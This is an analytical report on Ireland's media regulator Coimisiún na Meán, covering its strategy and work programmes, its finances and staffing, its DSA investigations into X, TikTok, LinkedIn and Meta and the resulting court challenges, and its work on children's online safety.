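# Coimisiún na Meán's strategy, work programmes and annual reports

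## What Coimisiún na Meán regulates, and the plans and reports it publishes

Coimisiún na Meán (Irish for "media commission") is Ireland's regulator for broadcasting, video-on-demand and online safety. It opened on 15 March 2023 under the Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022, which amended the Broadcasting Act 2009 and dissolved the previous regulator, the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland. The commission took over the authority's staff and its work with radio and television. Its larger new task is to make sure online platforms follow Irish and EU rules on illegal and harmful content.

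That task matters outside Ireland because EU law gives national regulators a leading role over the platforms based in their country, and many of the biggest have their EU base in Ireland. At the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Work Programme* (2023), the EU had identified 19 very large platforms and search engines (those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU), and 11 had their European headquarters in Ireland. By the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey Report* (2025), 15 out of 25 did.

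### Remit and limits

An executive chairperson and four commissioners run the organisation and take the big decisions jointly. In 2025 the chair was Jeremy Godfrey. Niamh Hodnett led on online safety, John Evans on digital services, Aoife MacEvilly on broadcasting and video-on-demand, and Rónán Ó Domhnaill on media development, which includes the schemes that fund programmes and journalism.

According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Strategy Statement 2025* (2025), the regulator oversees broadcasters, video-on-demand providers and online services whose EU presence is in Ireland. Its work with platforms usually concerns their systems, such as how they handle users' reports of illegal content. It describes itself in the statement as neither a content moderator nor a censor, and it cannot compel the immediate removal of online content or tell media organisations what to publish. Someone who complains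 to the regulator about a video should therefore expect advice, and perhaps scrutiny of the platform, before any removal.

The regulator uses the name Online Safety Framework for three sets of rules taken together:

- The Online Safety Code is Ireland's own set of binding rules for video-sharing platforms. The regulator published it in October 2024.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law covering a much wider range of services, including social networks, marketplaces, app stores and travel booking sites. Coimisiún na Meán has been Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, the lead national authority for this law, since February 2024.
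- The EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation applies to companies that host users' content. Here somebody in Ireland can order a removal, but it is the national police, An Garda Síochána. The media regulator oversees the precautions that hosts take and imposes the penalties.

In Coimisiún na Meán's *Annual Report 2024* (2026), the commissioners wrote that with all three in place "the era of self-regulation for online platforms has ended". That is a fair description of the rules, but it does not mean that the platforms comply with them. The commissioners named compliance as their next task.

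Coimisiún na Meán and the European Commission share enforcement of the DSA, but the Irish regulator's own accounts of the division differ slightly. Coimisiún na Meán (2025), in its first activity report under the act, named the Commission as the enforcer for very large platforms and search engines. In the Strategy Statement, it wrote that it regulates those services jointly with the Commission. The 2023 programme helps to reconcile the two accounts. Very large services have extra duties, such as dealing with the wider risks they pose to society, and the Irish regulator expected to assist the Commission with these. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission investigated Meta's reporting tool, its complaint mechanism and its use of "dark patterns" (manipulative interface design) in cooperation with Coimisiún na Meán, which passed on dozens of user complaints. Irish authorities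 enforce the DSA for smaller services based in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán does most of this, but the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission handles three articles on online marketplaces.

### Four kinds of document

The regulator sets out its plans in a Strategy Statement and a yearly work programme, and reports on its activities in an annual report and a separate DSA activity report. These documents have different legal origins and readers, and come out at different times.

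| Document | Legal basis | Period | Who receives it | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy Statement | Broadcasting Act 2009, as amended | Three years; the first runs from 2025 to 2027 | The minister responsible for media | 24 April 2025 |
| Work programme | Section 29 of the Broadcasting Act | One year | The minister, before 31 October of the previous year | For 2025: 24 April 2025. For 2026: March 2026 |
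| Annual report | Broadcasting Act 2009, as amended | Calendar year | The minister and parliament, with audited accounts | For 2024: January 2026 |
| DSA activity report | Article 55 of the DSA | Calendar year | The European Commission and the European Board for Digital Services | For 2024: April 2025 |

The Commission chairs the European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national coordinators together. Article 55 requires figures on users' complaints and on the orders that national authorities have sent to online services about illegal content or information, according to the introduction to the *Digital Services Act Annual Activity Report 2025* from AKOS, Slovenia's coordinator.

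The regulator published two accounts of 2024, nine months apart. The one covering its DSA work was available by April 2025, but the financial accounts and the full record of its work on broadcasting and funding did not appear until January 2026. The annual report includes the state auditor's opinion, which may explain part of the delay. Another Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2026), took half as long to publish its annual report for 2025, which came out on 30 June 2026.

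It is unclear whether Coimisiún na Meán has published its DSA report for 2025. In March 2026 its web page *Digital Services Act* had only the report for 2024, and no 2025 report has been found since. Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), published its 2025 report on 30 April 2026.

The plans are also late. The law required the first Strategy Statement "as soon as practicable" after the regulator's establishment, but work on it began fourteen months later, in May 2024. Coimisiún na Meán announced in its *Response to Consultation* (2025) that the final text would go online on 13 March 2025. Its press release, preserved as Screen Producers Ireland's *Coimisiún na Meán Strategy Statement and Work Programme* (2025), is from 24 April. By then, almost a third of the plan's first year had passed.

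### What the Strategy Statement commits the regulator to

The Strategy Statement has three layers. At the top are six strategic outcomes, each a description of what the media landscape should be like:

- one that upholds children's rights and wellbeing;
- one that supports democracy and reduces the impact of disinformation;
- one that consumers can trust, with protection from exploitation and fraud;
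- one that sustains Irish culture and a plural Irish media sector;
- one that promotes equality, diversity and inclusion;
- one that strengthens public health and safety.

Six "delivery tools" sit below the outcomes and describe the regulator's external work: holding companies to account, taking a leading role in EU regulation, supporting the public, developing the Irish media sector, cooperating with other bodies, and research. Five "enablers" concern the organisation itself: leadership and governance, people, systems and data, communications, and sustainability.

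Coimisiún na Meán calls its outcomes aspirational, does not expect to achieve them in full by 2027, and writes that they are "not directly within our control". That is reasonable, because the outcomes also depend on others. For example, one sign of success under public safety is that content unlawfully inciting civil disorder becomes less common, which depends on platforms, courts and the people who post. It is easier to hold the regulator to its projects, because an outsider can check whether it has finished a set of guidelines, for instance. The only priority project under public safety for 2025 was to write a medium-term action plan for public safety and public health. However, completing a project may not change the outcome.

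Indicators are supposed to connect the two. The regulator undertook to spend the first year of the strategy, which ended in December 2025, establishing "qualitative and quantitative indicators", to track them over the life of the plan, and to report on the results in its next Strategy Statement. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 work programme contains any indicators, and no separate list appears to have been published. The regulator may well be using a set internally. But if it first publishes the indicators alongside the results, the public will not be able to tell whether it already knew the results when it chose them.

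Coimisiún na Meán held a public consultation on its draft strategy from 6 November to 4 December 2024 and received 12 submissions from 11 respondents. Most came from broadcasters, publishers and producers, including RTÉ, Sky Ireland and Mediahuis. The others came from the National Disability Authority, An Coimisiún Toghcháin (Ireland's electoral commission) and Technology Ireland, a trade group within the business lobby Ibec. No children's charity or digital rights group responded, although the regulator had spoken to young people and youth organisations earlier.

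Technology Ireland asked the regulator to publish its indicators together with the framework for implementing the strategy. Coimisiún na Meán committed to publishing the work programmes and to reporting on the strategy's effectiveness in its next strategy, but did not take up the request about indicators. It also declined the group's request to consult on each year's work programme, saying that the programmes would follow a strategy on which it had already consulted.

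The regulator kept to its draft on most other points. RTÉ proposed economic sustainability as a separate outcome, but the regulator thought the existing wording covered it. Sky Ireland and Audiovisual Ireland raised piracy, and the regulator replied that pirated material is already illegal content and needs no separate mention. Technology Ireland objected to "courage" as one of the regulator's values, arguing that regulators should not take risks or challenge the status quo. The regulator kept it, replying that its work involves taking calculated risks.

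The regulator accepted only small changes. It named community broadcasters and the electoral commission in the text, restored a missing reference to the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, and referred to artificial intelligence more explicitly. It seems to have made one accepted edit only in part. Screen Producers Ireland had supplied a list of content types that included "documentary", and the regulator said it had adopted the wording except for the word "screen", but the list in the final text also leaves out "documentary".

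### The work programmes, 2023 to 2026

The regulator has published three work programmes. Lacourt (2023), in *Media Regulator publishes work programme*, dates the first to 20 June 2023. The first programme ran until February 2024, the second covers 2025, and the third covers 2026.

In its 2023 programme, Coimisiún na Meán scheduled a 2024 work plan for the last quarter of 2023 and an update for early 2024, but no published copy of either has been found. In January 2025, its web page *Our Strategy* mentioned a forthcoming programme for 2025 but none for 2024. The regulator may have sent one to the minister without publishing it. 2024, when DSA enforcement began and the Online Safety Code took effect, is the only year without a public plan to compare with the results.

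The first work programme is the most useful of the three for tracking delays, because it assigns the regulator's public deliverables to quarters. The regulator planned to adopt the Online Safety Code in the last quarter of 2023 but published the final version in October 2024, about a year late. Subject to approvals, it also hoped to open two journalism funding schemes, for court reporting and local democracy reporting, in the same quarter of 2023. They opened in late 2024, also about a year late.

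Coimisiún na Meán's *Work Programme 2025* (2025) has no such timetable. It lists 28 priority projects under the six outcomes, and another nine for the tools and enablers. Of the 28, nine belong to Irish culture and media and five to children, while public safety has only one, the action plan. A grid shows which other outcomes each project supports. The regulator promised only to "commence or progress" the projects during the year, so it could meet that commitment just by starting them.

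Coimisiún na Meán's *2026 Work Programme* (2026) drops the grid. It lists about 70 items across 13 programme areas. The introduction refers to the six outcomes, but the programme does not link individual items to them. It does make a firmer commitment to delivery. The regulator aims to deliver the projects within the year, though it allows that complex ones may take longer.

People who know the regulator mainly through its dealings with social media companies may be surprised by the balance of the 2026 programme. About 20 of the items, in four areas, concern broadcasting and the Irish media sector:

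- For broadcasters and video-on-demand services, the regulator plans a new framework for checking compliance, new complaint procedures, rules on European works in on-demand catalogues, and a pilot study of the quality of subtitles and Irish Sign Language.
- For public service media, it is revising the framework by which it oversees performance, and will write guidelines on giving content of general interest due prominence. It is also preparing a new broadcasting services strategy.
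- Its funding plans include a fifth version of Sound & Vision, the main scheme for programmes, as well as new funds for community media and for careers and training.
- On diversity, it intends to monitor public service broadcasters and to add equality criteria to Sound & Vision.

Three areas with about 15 items deal directly with online safety, covering the protection of minors, staff routines for supervising platforms under the three sets of rules, and work on online hate, terrorist content and other risks. Another area prepares the regulator for new legal functions under EU laws on media freedom, accessibility, political advertising and artificial intelligence. A short area on democracy contains the policy on media plurality and the first steps of an electoral integrity strategy. A more mixed area on policy and practice includes a policy on "content limitation notices", which, judging by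 their name, would restrict particular content. This policy is worth watching because the regulator has no power of immediate take-down.

The remaining three areas concern the organisation itself and contain 22 items, more than there are on online safety. They include a case management system, a data forensics team, new finance software, offices of the right size and a new contract for the contact centre. This is unsurprising for a body three years old, but it means that people outside the regulator will not see a good part of what it calls priority projects.

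Some items from 2025 also appear in 2026. Guidance on identifying and reporting illegal online hate was due to be developed and published in 2025, and is due to be developed in 2026. The action plan on public health, part of the only public safety project for 2025, is still to be finalised.

### Following one promise: data for vetted researchers

No single document gives the history of a commitment. Data access for researchers is a good test case because Coimisiún na Meán mentions it in every plan and largely controls the decision.

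Article 40 of the DSA allows independent researchers to obtain data that very large platforms do not make public, in order to study systemic risks, meaning the harms a service may cause across society. The researcher must first gain the status of "vetted researcher". As Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out, an applicant has to meet seven conditions:

1. affiliation with a research organisation;
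2. independence from commercial interests;
3. disclosure of funding;
4. adequate data security and confidentiality;
5. a request that is necessary and proportionate to the research;
6. a purpose connected with systemic risk in the EU;
7. a commitment to publish the results free of charge.

An applicant can apply directly to Coimisiún na Meán in Dublin or through the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application. Section 187 of the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), the consolidated text of the Irish law, provides for both routes. For a platform established in Ireland, Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision in either case, then sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. TikTok states on its *Vetted researcher data access* page that it does not accept applications sent directly to it.

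In June 2023 the regulator planned to have its procedures for vetted researchers fully in place by 17 February 2024. During 2024 its research team designed the process and contributed to the EU rules that would govern it. The regulator approved no researchers that year because those rules did not yet exist. The European Commission was to set them in a delegated act, which is a detailed supplementary law. In its 2025 Strategy Statement the regulator committed to "enable research by vetted researchers", and under the 2025 programme the team was to "continue its work" on access.

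The European Commission (2025) adopted the delegated act on data access in July 2025. Coimisiún na Meán welcomed it in *European Commission adopts Delegated Act on Data Access* and looked forward to applications in the autumn. The application portal opened on 28 October. One team applied that day for TikTok data through the Dutch coordinator, and described the result in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The team received the Irish regulator's refusal on 19 February 2026, after around 80 working days, the period the delegated act specifies. The application had failed five of the seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests and data security.

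A month later, in its 2026 programme, the regulator listed a project to "finalise" the work for vetted researchers to "go-live". The scheme was already open by then, as the regulator was receiving applications and had turned down at least one. The regulator does not define "go-live", but it most likely means the point when an approved researcher gets data.

The European Commission was responsible for most of the delay up to October 2025, because Coimisiún na Meán could not run the procedure until the Commission had written it. Responsibility after that date is more mixed. The Irish regulator issued guidance for the process only in February 2026, the month of the refusal, when the portal had been open for more than three months. However, demand has been modest so far. The European Commission counted 49 applications in total to all the national coordinators by 19 May 2026, whereas 116 researchers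 had answered the Irish regulator's survey on data access a year earlier.

The most recent account of the Irish position is a web page by the law firm Matheson, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, which was online in June 2026. At the time of writing, Matheson knew of one rejected application and reported that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet used its power to request data from a platform. The regulator may have made its first request in the six months since then.

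## Staff, money and enforcement

Coimisiún na Meán's latest full-year report covers 2024. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) came out eleven months after the end of 2023, and the 2024 report took thirteen months. At that pace, the 2025 report would appear in early 2027. The regulator's figures on staff, spending and complaints are therefore almost two years old. Its investigations are easier to follow because it announces each one when it opens it.

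### Staff

Coimisiún na Meán had 79 staff at the start of 2024, 174 by June and 209 by December, including the commissioners (208 according to their foreword). It ran more than 50 recruitment competitions that year and received over 3,000 applications. It then asked the Department of Public Expenditure for nearly 100 more posts. By March 2026 it had almost 300 staff, roughly the number it would have if the department had approved them all.

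The commissioners delegated none of their functions in 2024, even as the organisation grew, and took every decision themselves over 57 meetings. The broadcasting commissioner's post was vacant for four months, which left only four commissioners. It will be harder for the commissioners to keep taking every decision themselves as investigations become ready for decision.

### Income, spending and the levy

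The regulator's income in 2024 was €41.52 million, including €28.03 million from a levy on regulated companies and a state grant of €11.8 million. Online services paid €16.2 million, which was 58% of the levy and 39% of all income. The regulator sets the levy each year by order, and it opened its consultation on the 2027 order on 1 September 2026.

Spending was €30.9 million, about €10.6 million less than income. Hiring probably explains some of the gap, since many of the 209 people on the payroll in December had been paid for only part of the year.

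Legal costs were €5.8 million, almost a fifth of spending. About half went on advice and half on four court actions. The figure for court actions includes an estimate of what the regulator may have to pay other parties, so the regulator may not have paid the full amount by the end of the year. It expects such costs to continue because companies can ask the courts to review its decisions.

The regulator's first accounts, for 2023, cover only the nine and a half months after it opened, so comparing raw totals exaggerates growth. For example, total spending on legal advice rose by 81% between the two sets of accounts, but average monthly spending rose by 43%.

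| Cost | 2023 (9.5 months) | 2024 (12 months) | Per month, 2023 | Per month, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | €1,632,000 | €2,958,000 | €172,000 | €247,000 |
| Other expert advice | €780,000 | €402,000 | €82,000 | €34,000 |
| All consultancy, including legal advice | €2,822,000 | €3,733,000 | €297,000 | €311,000 |
| Court proceedings | none | €2,858,000 | none | €238,000 |
| Travel and subsistence | €50,000 | €204,000 | €5,000 | €17,000 |

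The regulator's total monthly spending on consultancy hardly grew, with more going to lawyers and less to other experts. Litigation was the large new cost.

The pay figures are also hard to compare, because those for 2023 cover only nine and a half months. The regulator lists 18 people who received more than €60,000 in 2023 and 71 in 2024, but somebody on €75,000 a year would have received less than €60,000 in the 2023 period and so would be missing from the first list. The highest earner received an amount in the €190,000s in 2023, equivalent to between €240,000 and €253,000 over a full year, and an amount in the €250,000s in 2024.

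The state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, gave the 2024 accounts a clean opinion on 2 December 2025, with no further matters to report. The regulator's internal auditors rated its system of internal control "Limited", which means weaknesses serious enough to put an organisation's objectives at risk. The two results are compatible because the state auditor assessed whether the accounts were right, while the internal auditors assessed whether the organisation had reliable procedures for managing risk and catching mistakes.

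Much of the problem arose because Coimisiún na Meán had grown but kept the controls of its much smaller predecessor, which the commissioners accept were "not fit for purpose". Some policies were out of date or did not exist, and individual divisions had no risk registers until December 2024. The review was also late. The commissioners received the final report on 27 November 2025, although the code for Irish state bodies allows three months after the end of the year. They have since approved a new control framework.

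### How a case moves from supervision to a fine

Supervision is continuous monitoring. Staff read the risk assessments and audits that very large platforms must submit. They also ask the companies for information, meet them and press them to make changes. They can do all this without finding a company in breach.

A formal investigation starts when the regulator has reason to suspect a specific breach. In X's case, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, an "authorised person" at the regulator reached that view in October 2025 and directed an officer to investigate. The regulator sent the company a notice in November. Supervisors are usually the first to suspect a breach, and a separate investigations team then investigates it.

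The regulator can impose a sanction only at the end of an investigation. It can fine a company up to 6% of turnover for breaching the DSA, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*. The limit under the Online Safety Code is 10% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater.

The regulator describes its supervision as risk-based, which means that it concentrates on the services that could do users the most harm. Three of its four supervision teams deal only with very large platforms, and the fourth is responsible for every other service. In 2024 the regulator contacted about 400 of these smaller services, mostly to ask whether they met basic duties, such as giving users a point of contact. With that many services, the fourth team's attention to each one must be fairly light. A compliance questionnaire led to improvements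 at five internet service providers, which the regulator does not name.

### The record for 2024

The supervisors sent very large platforms and search engines 18 formal requests for information about their contact points and their tools for reporting illegal content. They also held two round tables with platforms about the year's elections. The European Commission twice asked the regulator to help with Commission investigations, and the regulator agreed both times.

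Coimisiún na Meán received 322 complaints under the DSA. People in Ireland made 68, and coordinators in 19 other countries forwarded the other 254 because the company concerned was based in Ireland. Germany sent 82, the Netherlands 39, Finland 33, Italy and Spain three each, and France none. These differences probably reflect how well known each national complaints system was and how quickly each coordinator got to work, since users in Finland are unlikely to have had eleven times as many problems as users in Italy.

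None of these complaints led to a formal investigation in 2024. Irish law slows the procedure by requiring the regulator to assess a complaint twice, tell both sides what it proposes to do, and consider the company's response before making a final decision. The regulator was also still building its complaints team. Separately, its contact centre answered about 1,400 queries from the public between February and December.

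The DSA also relies on outside organisations, which the national coordinators must approve. In October 2024 the regulator certified Appeals Centre Europe to settle disputes between users and platforms out of court. Platforms must also give priority to reports of illegal content from organisations approved as "trusted flaggers". The regulator published an application form for this status in February 2024 and held an information event in September, but it approved no organisations that year. Hayes Solicitors' *Digital Services Act Enters Enforcement Phase and New Compliance Pressures Emerge* records that the first was the Central Bank of Ireland, on 2 April 2025. The bank's task is to report financial scams.

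Coimisiún na Meán reports that it sent a 2024 work programme to the minister, but the programme is not public, so it is hard to judge whether all this was more or less than the regulator had planned.

### Terrorist content

Under the EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation, the regulator can decide that a company is "exposed to terrorist content". The company must then take specific measures to limit the spread of that content and submit them to the regulator.

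The regulator's annual report names three companies that were subject to these decisions in 2024 (Meta, TikTok and X), but the next sentence refers to decisions on four hosting service providers. The most likely explanation is that the regulator counted services the second time, because the decisions on Meta covered both Facebook and Instagram.

After a decision of this kind, the regulator must judge whether the company's measures are good enough. At the end of 2024 it was still developing the framework for this, which it planned to finish in 2025.

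### The investigations since November 2025

The regulator's first DSA investigation began on 12 November 2025, 21 months after it became coordinator. The regulator wanted to know whether people who report a post to X can appeal if the company leaves the post up, and whether X properly tells them the outcome (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). The supervisors had raised the concern, and the campaign group HateAid and one user had supplied information.

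The regulator opened the next two investigations, into TikTok and LinkedIn, in December 2025. They followed a formal review, begun in September 2024, of the tools that platforms provide for reporting illegal content. According to Irish Tech News, the review began after an initial check, calls to the regulator's contact centre and complaints from other European regulators all suggested that people were having difficulty with these tools. The 18 information requests dealt with the same subject.

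In May 2026 Coimisiún na Meán opened two investigations into Meta. According to *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), it suspects that manipulative design keeps people from choosing a feed that does not depend on profiling, meaning the use of their personal data to select content. The DSA gives users that choice. Carolan (2026) notes in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe* that complaints played a part here too.

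| Opened | Service | Rules | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | X | DSA | Appeals when reported content stays up |
| December 2025 | TikTok | DSA | Tools for reporting illegal content |
| December 2025 | LinkedIn | DSA | Tools for reporting illegal content |
| 5 May 2026 | Facebook | DSA | Choice of a feed without profiling |
| 5 May 2026 | Instagram | DSA | Choice of a feed without profiling |
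| 8 September 2026 | X | Online Safety Code | Age checks and parental controls |

The most recent of these is the first under the Online Safety Code. In *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*, Molloy (2026) reports that the regulator was also involved at the time in four joint investigations that the European Commission had opened. One is probably the Commission's case against the fashion retailer Shein, which has its EU base in Ireland, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Fashion platform Shein faces EU probe* (2026) mentions that the Irish regulator has a role in it.

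There is no report of a decision or a fine in any of the six Irish cases up to early December 2026.

### The companies' court challenges

X and Meta have gone to court while the investigations are still under way. Most of what is known about their arguments concerns the DSA's phrase "the provider" of a service.

The regulator addressed its November 2025 notice to the provider of X in the EU and sent copies to X's Irish company, the American parent X Holdings Corp and Elon Musk personally. Musk and X Holdings replied that the Irish company was the only provider. They also argued that the regulator could not open an investigation into them before deciding whether they were providers. The regulator answered that the investigation would protect their rights and would not prejudice them in the meantime.

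On 5 December 2025 the European Commission published a decision in its own cases against X. The Commission treated the Irish company, two parent companies and Musk together as the provider, because Musk and the parents had decisive influence over the Irish company. Three days later the High Court in Dublin gave Musk and X Holdings permission to bring their challenge.

The dispute probably has a lot to do with money, because the maximum fine is a percentage of turnover and an Irish subsidiary's turnover may be much smaller than the whole group's. Meta similarly maintains that its Irish subsidiary is the sole provider of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and it asked the court in July 2026 to halt the May investigations, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026).

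X also objected to how the regulator handles complaints. In July it told the court that the regulator had acted unlawfully when it referred information to its supervision team (The Irish Times, *X accuses Coimisiún na Meán of ‘kicking the can down the road’*, 2026). This looks like the case that X lost on 8 October (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026). Complaints contributed to the investigations of both X and Meta, so a ruling that they could not go to the supervisors might have cut off one of the regulator's main sources of evidence. Later in July, X brought five more judicial review actions (Brennan, *Elon Musk's X brings another five judicial review actions*, 2026).

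Musk and X Holdings lost in November 2026, and Mr Justice Barry O'Donnell lifted the stay that had held up the investigation of X. He intended his ruling as a "lead judgment" that would allow shorter ones in the other cases, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026). A second challenge failed on 7 December. The winning argument was that a "provider" can consist of more than one legal entity, according to O’Loughlin's *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog* (2026).

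The regulator can now proceed against X, but the judge noted that Musk and X Holdings could raise the same issues again if the investigation goes against them. The regulator recorded €2.86 million for litigation in 2024, arising from four court actions. X and Meta brought more than four in 2026, so this year's bill is likely to be higher.

### Is enforcement too slow?

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, joined Bits of Freedom and two other organisations in complaining about Meta's feeds a year before the regulator opened its investigation. In EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), the groups welcomed the investigation but wrote that Meta's abuses had "already gone on for too long" and asked for a fast resolution.

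The regulator has replied publicly that it would not hesitate to defend the public's right to a safer online experience if it found violations, in a statement quoted by Savage in *Media regulator opens Meta probe over Facebook and Instagram algorithms*. This does not really answer a complaint about speed.

A better defence of Coimisiún na Meán is that it took on the DSA in February 2024 while it was still hiring most of its staff, and opened all six investigations within a ten-month period once it had them. The stay then delayed the X case. Germany's coordinator also started slowly, and heise online's *DSA Report* describes 2024 as a year of building up staff there.

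These arguments explain the delay up to late 2025 better than they explain the TikTok and LinkedIn cases. The regulator already suspected in September 2024 that people were struggling to report illegal content, and anyone with an account can test a reporting tool. Supervisors may have spent the following 15 months getting other platforms to improve their tools, which would be a good use of the time. But the regulator has published too little about individual platforms for outsiders to tell.

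The delay affects people outside Ireland too. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's DSA coordinator, received more than 2,000 DSA complaints in 2025. Most were about poorly explained decisions on accounts and content, or about reporting systems that were hard to use. It has to forward any complaints about companies based in Ireland to Coimisiún na Meán. Almost a third of the complaints Coimisiún na Meán received from abroad in 2024 came from Germany. German users who cannot find how to report a post on TikTok or LinkedIn are therefore waiting for the outcome of an Irish investigation.

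## Children's safety online

Children come first in Coimisiún na Meán's list of six strategic outcomes, and the only investigation so far under the Online Safety Code is about them. In the Strategy Statement, the regulator aims for media that uphold children's rights, wellbeing and development, and "their safe engagement with content". It lists six signs of success, some of which would be fairly easy to measure.

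| Sign of success | Could it be measured? |
|---|---|
| Content of social and cultural benefit to children, including more prominent Irish content made for and by them | Partly. Irish programmes are easy to count, but benefit is a matter of judgement |
| Access to content from varied sources that supports health, wellbeing, development and inclusion | Partly. The same problem applies |
| Children's rights and best interests as a primary consideration in how companies design and deliver content | Hardly, because it concerns companies' motives |
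| Less exposure to harmful content and conduct | Yes, by repeating the same survey of children |
| Changes in platforms' behaviour that reduce harm | The changes, yes. It is much harder to show that they reduced harm |
| Better informed and more confident parents and children | Yes, by survey, though confident people can still make unsafe choices |

In a September 2026 report by the charity CyberSafeKids, about a quarter of children aged eight to 15 said that some contact or content online had bothered them, according to the Irish Examiner's *New rules have failed to lower amount of harmful online content*. The share was the same a year earlier, though a year is a short time for new rules to work. The figure is a rough measure of exposure to harm, because "bothered" can mean anything from an unpleasant message to serious abuse. Coimisiún na Meán has published no comparable figure of its own.

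### The Online Safety Code and Article 28

The regulator has two main legal tools for protecting children online: the Online Safety Code and Article 28 of the DSA.

The Code deals with harmful video and the content that goes with it. In October 2024 Coimisiún na Meán applied it to ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Reddit, TikTok, Tumblr, Udemy, X and YouTube. Part A, which contains the general duties, took effect on 19 November 2024. It requires platforms to protect minors from content that may impair their physical, mental or moral development, as the media minister, Patrick O'Donovan, explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Online safety* (2025).

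Part B took effect on 21 July 2025 and is more specific:

- Platforms must prohibit users from uploading or sharing harmful content. This includes cyberbullying, child sexual abuse material, incitement to hatred or violence, and the promotion of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.
- They must use age assurance, meaning some method of establishing a user's age or age range, to keep children away from pornography and gratuitous violence.
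- They must offer parental controls for content that may impair the development of children under 16.

Article 28 is much more general and obliges online platforms that children can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their privacy, safety and security. The European Commission issued guidelines in 2025 on what this means in practice. Coimisiún na Meán and Ireland's Data Protection Commission welcomed the guidelines in a joint statement, *Advancing the safety of children and the protection of their personal data* (2025). They particularly liked the advice that platforms should review both the risks to children and the effect of any safeguards on children's other rights.

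Article 28 covers more services than the Code because it is not limited to video or to a list of companies. The Code's ten named platforms do not include Snapchat, which CyberSafeKids criticised together with TikTok, or any gaming service. In the same Dáil debate, the opposition deputy Ciarán Ahern said RTÉ journalists had opened accounts on a gaming platform, posing as children aged five, nine and 13. Nobody asked them to verify their age, and within about 12 hours of play they had come across simulated sexual acts and discussions of suicide.

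Coimisiún na Meán enforces the Code itself, but it shares enforcement of Article 28, like the rest of the DSA, with the European Commission. It can therefore act alone against a service such as Instagram over missing parental controls, but the European Commission would normally handle a broader case about how the service treats children.

The regulator has some influence on how the EU approaches Article 28. Since June 2024 it has been vice-chair of the national coordinators' working group on the protection of minors, one of eight groups that prepare documents for the European Board for Digital Services. This role gives it a say in drafting but no extra power over any platform. It also worked with the Commission and other coordinators on the guidelines.

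### Projects for 2025 and 2026

Part B and the pilot for children at imminent risk were among the main child-safety items for 2025. In the 2026 programme, Coimisiún na Meán lists five items under keeping minors safe: the same pilot, awareness campaigns, better checks on compliance with the Code and Article 28, two surveys, and moderation standards for child sexual abuse material.

The moderation standards could matter most to platforms. Part B already requires platforms to prohibit this material, so the standards would presumably set out how well they must detect and remove it. In 2026, the regulator plans to implement a "regulatory strategy" to establish the standards, but this does not commit it to finishing them that year.

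Coimisiún na Meán also wants stronger powers to protect children online. Its chair, Jeremy Godfrey, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that staff could demand information from platforms after a complaint, and that he hoped they would soon have wider powers to start investigations. Irish police had identified 151 child victims of online sexual exploitation the previous year, 16 of them in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Media regulator wants increased powers to investigate online platforms over child abuse* (2026).

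The awareness campaigns encourage people to report harmful content to platforms. One ran on radio, in print and on social media with support from the Department of Health, and included short videos about cyberbullying, eating disorders, self-harm and dangerous challenges (Coimisiún na Meán's *Campaign launched on the importance of reporting harmful content online*). The advice to report is sensible as long as the reporting tools work, and the TikTok and LinkedIn investigations are meant to establish whether they do.

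### Research on children

The regulator is leading the Irish part of EU Kids Online, a European study of children's internet use. According to Better Internet for Kids' *IE Country Profile 2026* (2026), researchers are interviewing a nationally representative sample of 1,000 children and their parents face to face, and results are due in 2026. The regulator has also commissioned the Economic and Social Research Institute to study secondary school students' experiences online. It planned to begin a separate survey, Irish Kids Online, in 2026.

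These studies could provide the figures that the Strategy Statement lacks, especially on exposure to harm and how confident families feel. But Irish Kids Online is starting after Part B took effect, so it cannot show children's online lives before then. The regulator will need earlier data from another source if it wants to attribute any improvement to the Code.

Coimisiún na Meán's review of existing research on social media and children's mental health covers positive and negative effects, as well as measures meant to protect children. When the regulator last reported on it, in the 2024 annual report, the review was "ongoing" and staff were updating an earlier draft. That report came out in January 2026, but its research pages seem to date from about a year earlier, because they refer to work due in February and March 2025 as still to come. The regulator may therefore have finished the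 review since then.

A study of harmful and offensive media content, carried out with the Irish Film Classification Office, was further along. The researchers had surveyed 1,000 people, held focus groups with adults, and were about to start focus groups with children in partnership with the Ombudsman for Children.

### The pilot for children at imminent risk

In its Strategy Statement, the regulator promised to set up ways to help users who face an imminent risk of serious or widespread harm. The 2025 work programme narrowed this to a pilot for children at imminent risk from online content. The regulator said the pilot would inform its thinking about a wider scheme for individual complaints, according to the Law Society Gazette's *CnaM plans support initiative for children* (2025).

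In April 2025 the regulator described the "development" of a pilot. By March 2026 it was planning the "continuation" of one that "provides support to children", so the pilot probably started between those dates. Very little else is public. The regulator has not explained in its plans who can refer a child, what counts as imminent risk or what staff do once they hear of a case. Staff may be contacting platforms on a child's behalf or directing families to the police and other services.

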